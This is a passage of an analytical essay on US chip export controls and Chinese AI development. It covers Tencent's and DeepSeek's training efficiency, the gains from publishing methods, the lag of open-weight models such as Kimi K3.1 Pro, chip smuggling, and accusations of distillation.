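The H20, which replaced the H800 after the October 2023 controls, had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with the usual 80. In November 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model trained on H20s. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) cite the model in *Whack-a-Chip* as evidence that better software can defeat controls on hardware.

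Tencent's published code used a 16-bit number format from Google and Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, which spread the model across many chips. It also turned on an Nvidia feature that lets chips read one another's memory without going through the server's main processor. Tencent was therefore mostly applying tools that American companies had made freely available, much as French spinners adopted British machines under Napoleon's blockade.

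Gupta and colleagues probably understate what using the H20 cost Tencent, because they put its performance at three quarters of the H100's. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, a training run that takes two months on 2,000 H100s would need more than 12,000 H20s to finish in the same time. Hunyuan-Large shows that a rich company can train a good model on H20s, but not that it can do so cheaply. Tencent also didn't rely on H20s alone. It had said it used A100s for an image model, and a team that had worked with Tencent used H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell to China, for a video-game model.

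### Who gains when methods are public

DeepSeek publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models, so developers in other countries can make the same savings. If an American company has 100 units of compute and a Chinese one has 10, a method that doubles efficiency gives them the equivalent of 200 and 20. The American company can use its extra 100 units to train a larger model, or to serve ten times as many additional customers as the Chinese company can with its extra 10. CSIS concludes that DeepSeek's discoveries could help American firms more than Chinese ones.

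The ratio between the two companies stays at ten to one, so whether the leader gains more depends on what compute is worth to each. If the Chinese company had kept the method secret instead of publishing it, the ratio would have fallen to five to one.

South Korea, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, has already benefited. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model that uses DeepSeek's compressed cache and is part of a government programme to develop Korean AI. Its developers planned to train it for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s, or about 860,000 GPU-hours. This is less than a third of what V3 took, although each B200 is much faster than an H800.

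Publishing also helps other Chinese companies, which can skip experiments that DeepSeek has already paid for. Chinese companies can also learn from the software and research that American companies release. But as long as American companies keep many of their training methods secret, China will share more than it gets back.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2026

DeepSeek has kept using its savings to train bigger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active at a time, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services.

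*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a smaller model whose base version is about as good as V4-Pro's. By the same rule, it took less than half as much compute to train. DeepSeek also reduced the part of the cache that grows with the length of a text to 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 70 for V3. This helps China now because high-bandwidth memory is what Huawei's AI chips lack most. But DeepSeek introduced its compressed cache in May 2024, seven months before the United States restricted sales of that memory. American companies want smaller caches too, because AI agents working on long tasks have to keep track of a lot of text.

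DeepSeek has also made its models less dependent on fast links. In V4, its engineers divided the experts into small groups, so that chips can start on one group while data for the next is still arriving. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use with this method. The engineers now advise chipmakers that bandwidth beyond a certain point brings little benefit. A control that only slowed the links between chips would therefore harm DeepSeek less today than in 2022.

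These tests are better evidence that Chinese chips can run models than that they can train them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) also describes how to run DeepSeek's models on a system of 384 Huawei chips. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips failed. Neither the V4 tests nor the CloudMatrix work shows that Chinese chips can train a leading model at a competitive cost.

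Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, is the strongest Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and cost twice as much to use. It builds on Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the main difference is in post-training. Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. So Moonshot's latest step towards the frontier came at least partly from using more compute.

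*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models by 3 December. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January.

The lag can look longer on other tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so private tests probably better show how it handles new tasks.

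### Why the lag is so short

Chinese models are months behind American ones, while Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. General improvement in training methods explains only part of why the models lag less than the chips. If an American company trains a model with ten times Moonshot's compute, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, Moonshot needs ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1 years, to match it. At that rate, a three-month lag would correspond to the American company using only about 1.3 times as much compute.

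Moonshot must therefore have more compute per model than that example assumes, better methods than its rivals, or some way of learning from them. The extra compute is quite possible even though the United States has far more chips in total, because American companies divide theirs among many models, experiments and customers.

Many of the chips in China are foreign, and a good number arrived legally. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year after the October 2022 controls, though not all of that was for AI chips. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success largely to the gap in the first rules that allowed legal chip sales to continue. It also describes reporting on eight networks that smuggled H100s, each with evidence of more than $100 million in Chinese deals. Other companies rented chips. iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI firms under US sanctions, reportedly used A100s through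 a cloud provider.

V3 was probably trained on H800s. As CSIS notes, its engineers would have had little reason to work so hard to get around slow links between chips if they had been using H100s. This doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for its other research or for later models. If a Chinese company trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, its success is evidence that the controls leaked, but it is weak evidence about whether scarcity made the company more inventive.

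Chinese companies may also have saved compute through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often answered that they were ChatGPT. Those answers are suggestive, but a model could also learn to say this from the many ChatGPT conversations on the internet.

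The accusations grew louder in the autumn of 2026, as American companies strengthened their defences against distillation and Chinese ones released few notable models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to original changes in its architecture. It presents K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese progress does not depend entirely on copying, since Moonshot improved its model after the defences went up. The improvement is reasonable evidence against the most extreme version of the accusation. But Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only a few months after K3, and any answers collected earlier would still have been useful for training.

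Chip shortages may not be the main reason for the remaining lag either. Raschka found that Ergo, an open model from Amazon, was 177 days behind the best closed models, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, though it may not have been aiming for the highest score. Money, talent and the decision to commit both to one very large model also affect how far behind a company is, and export controls influence those only indirectly.
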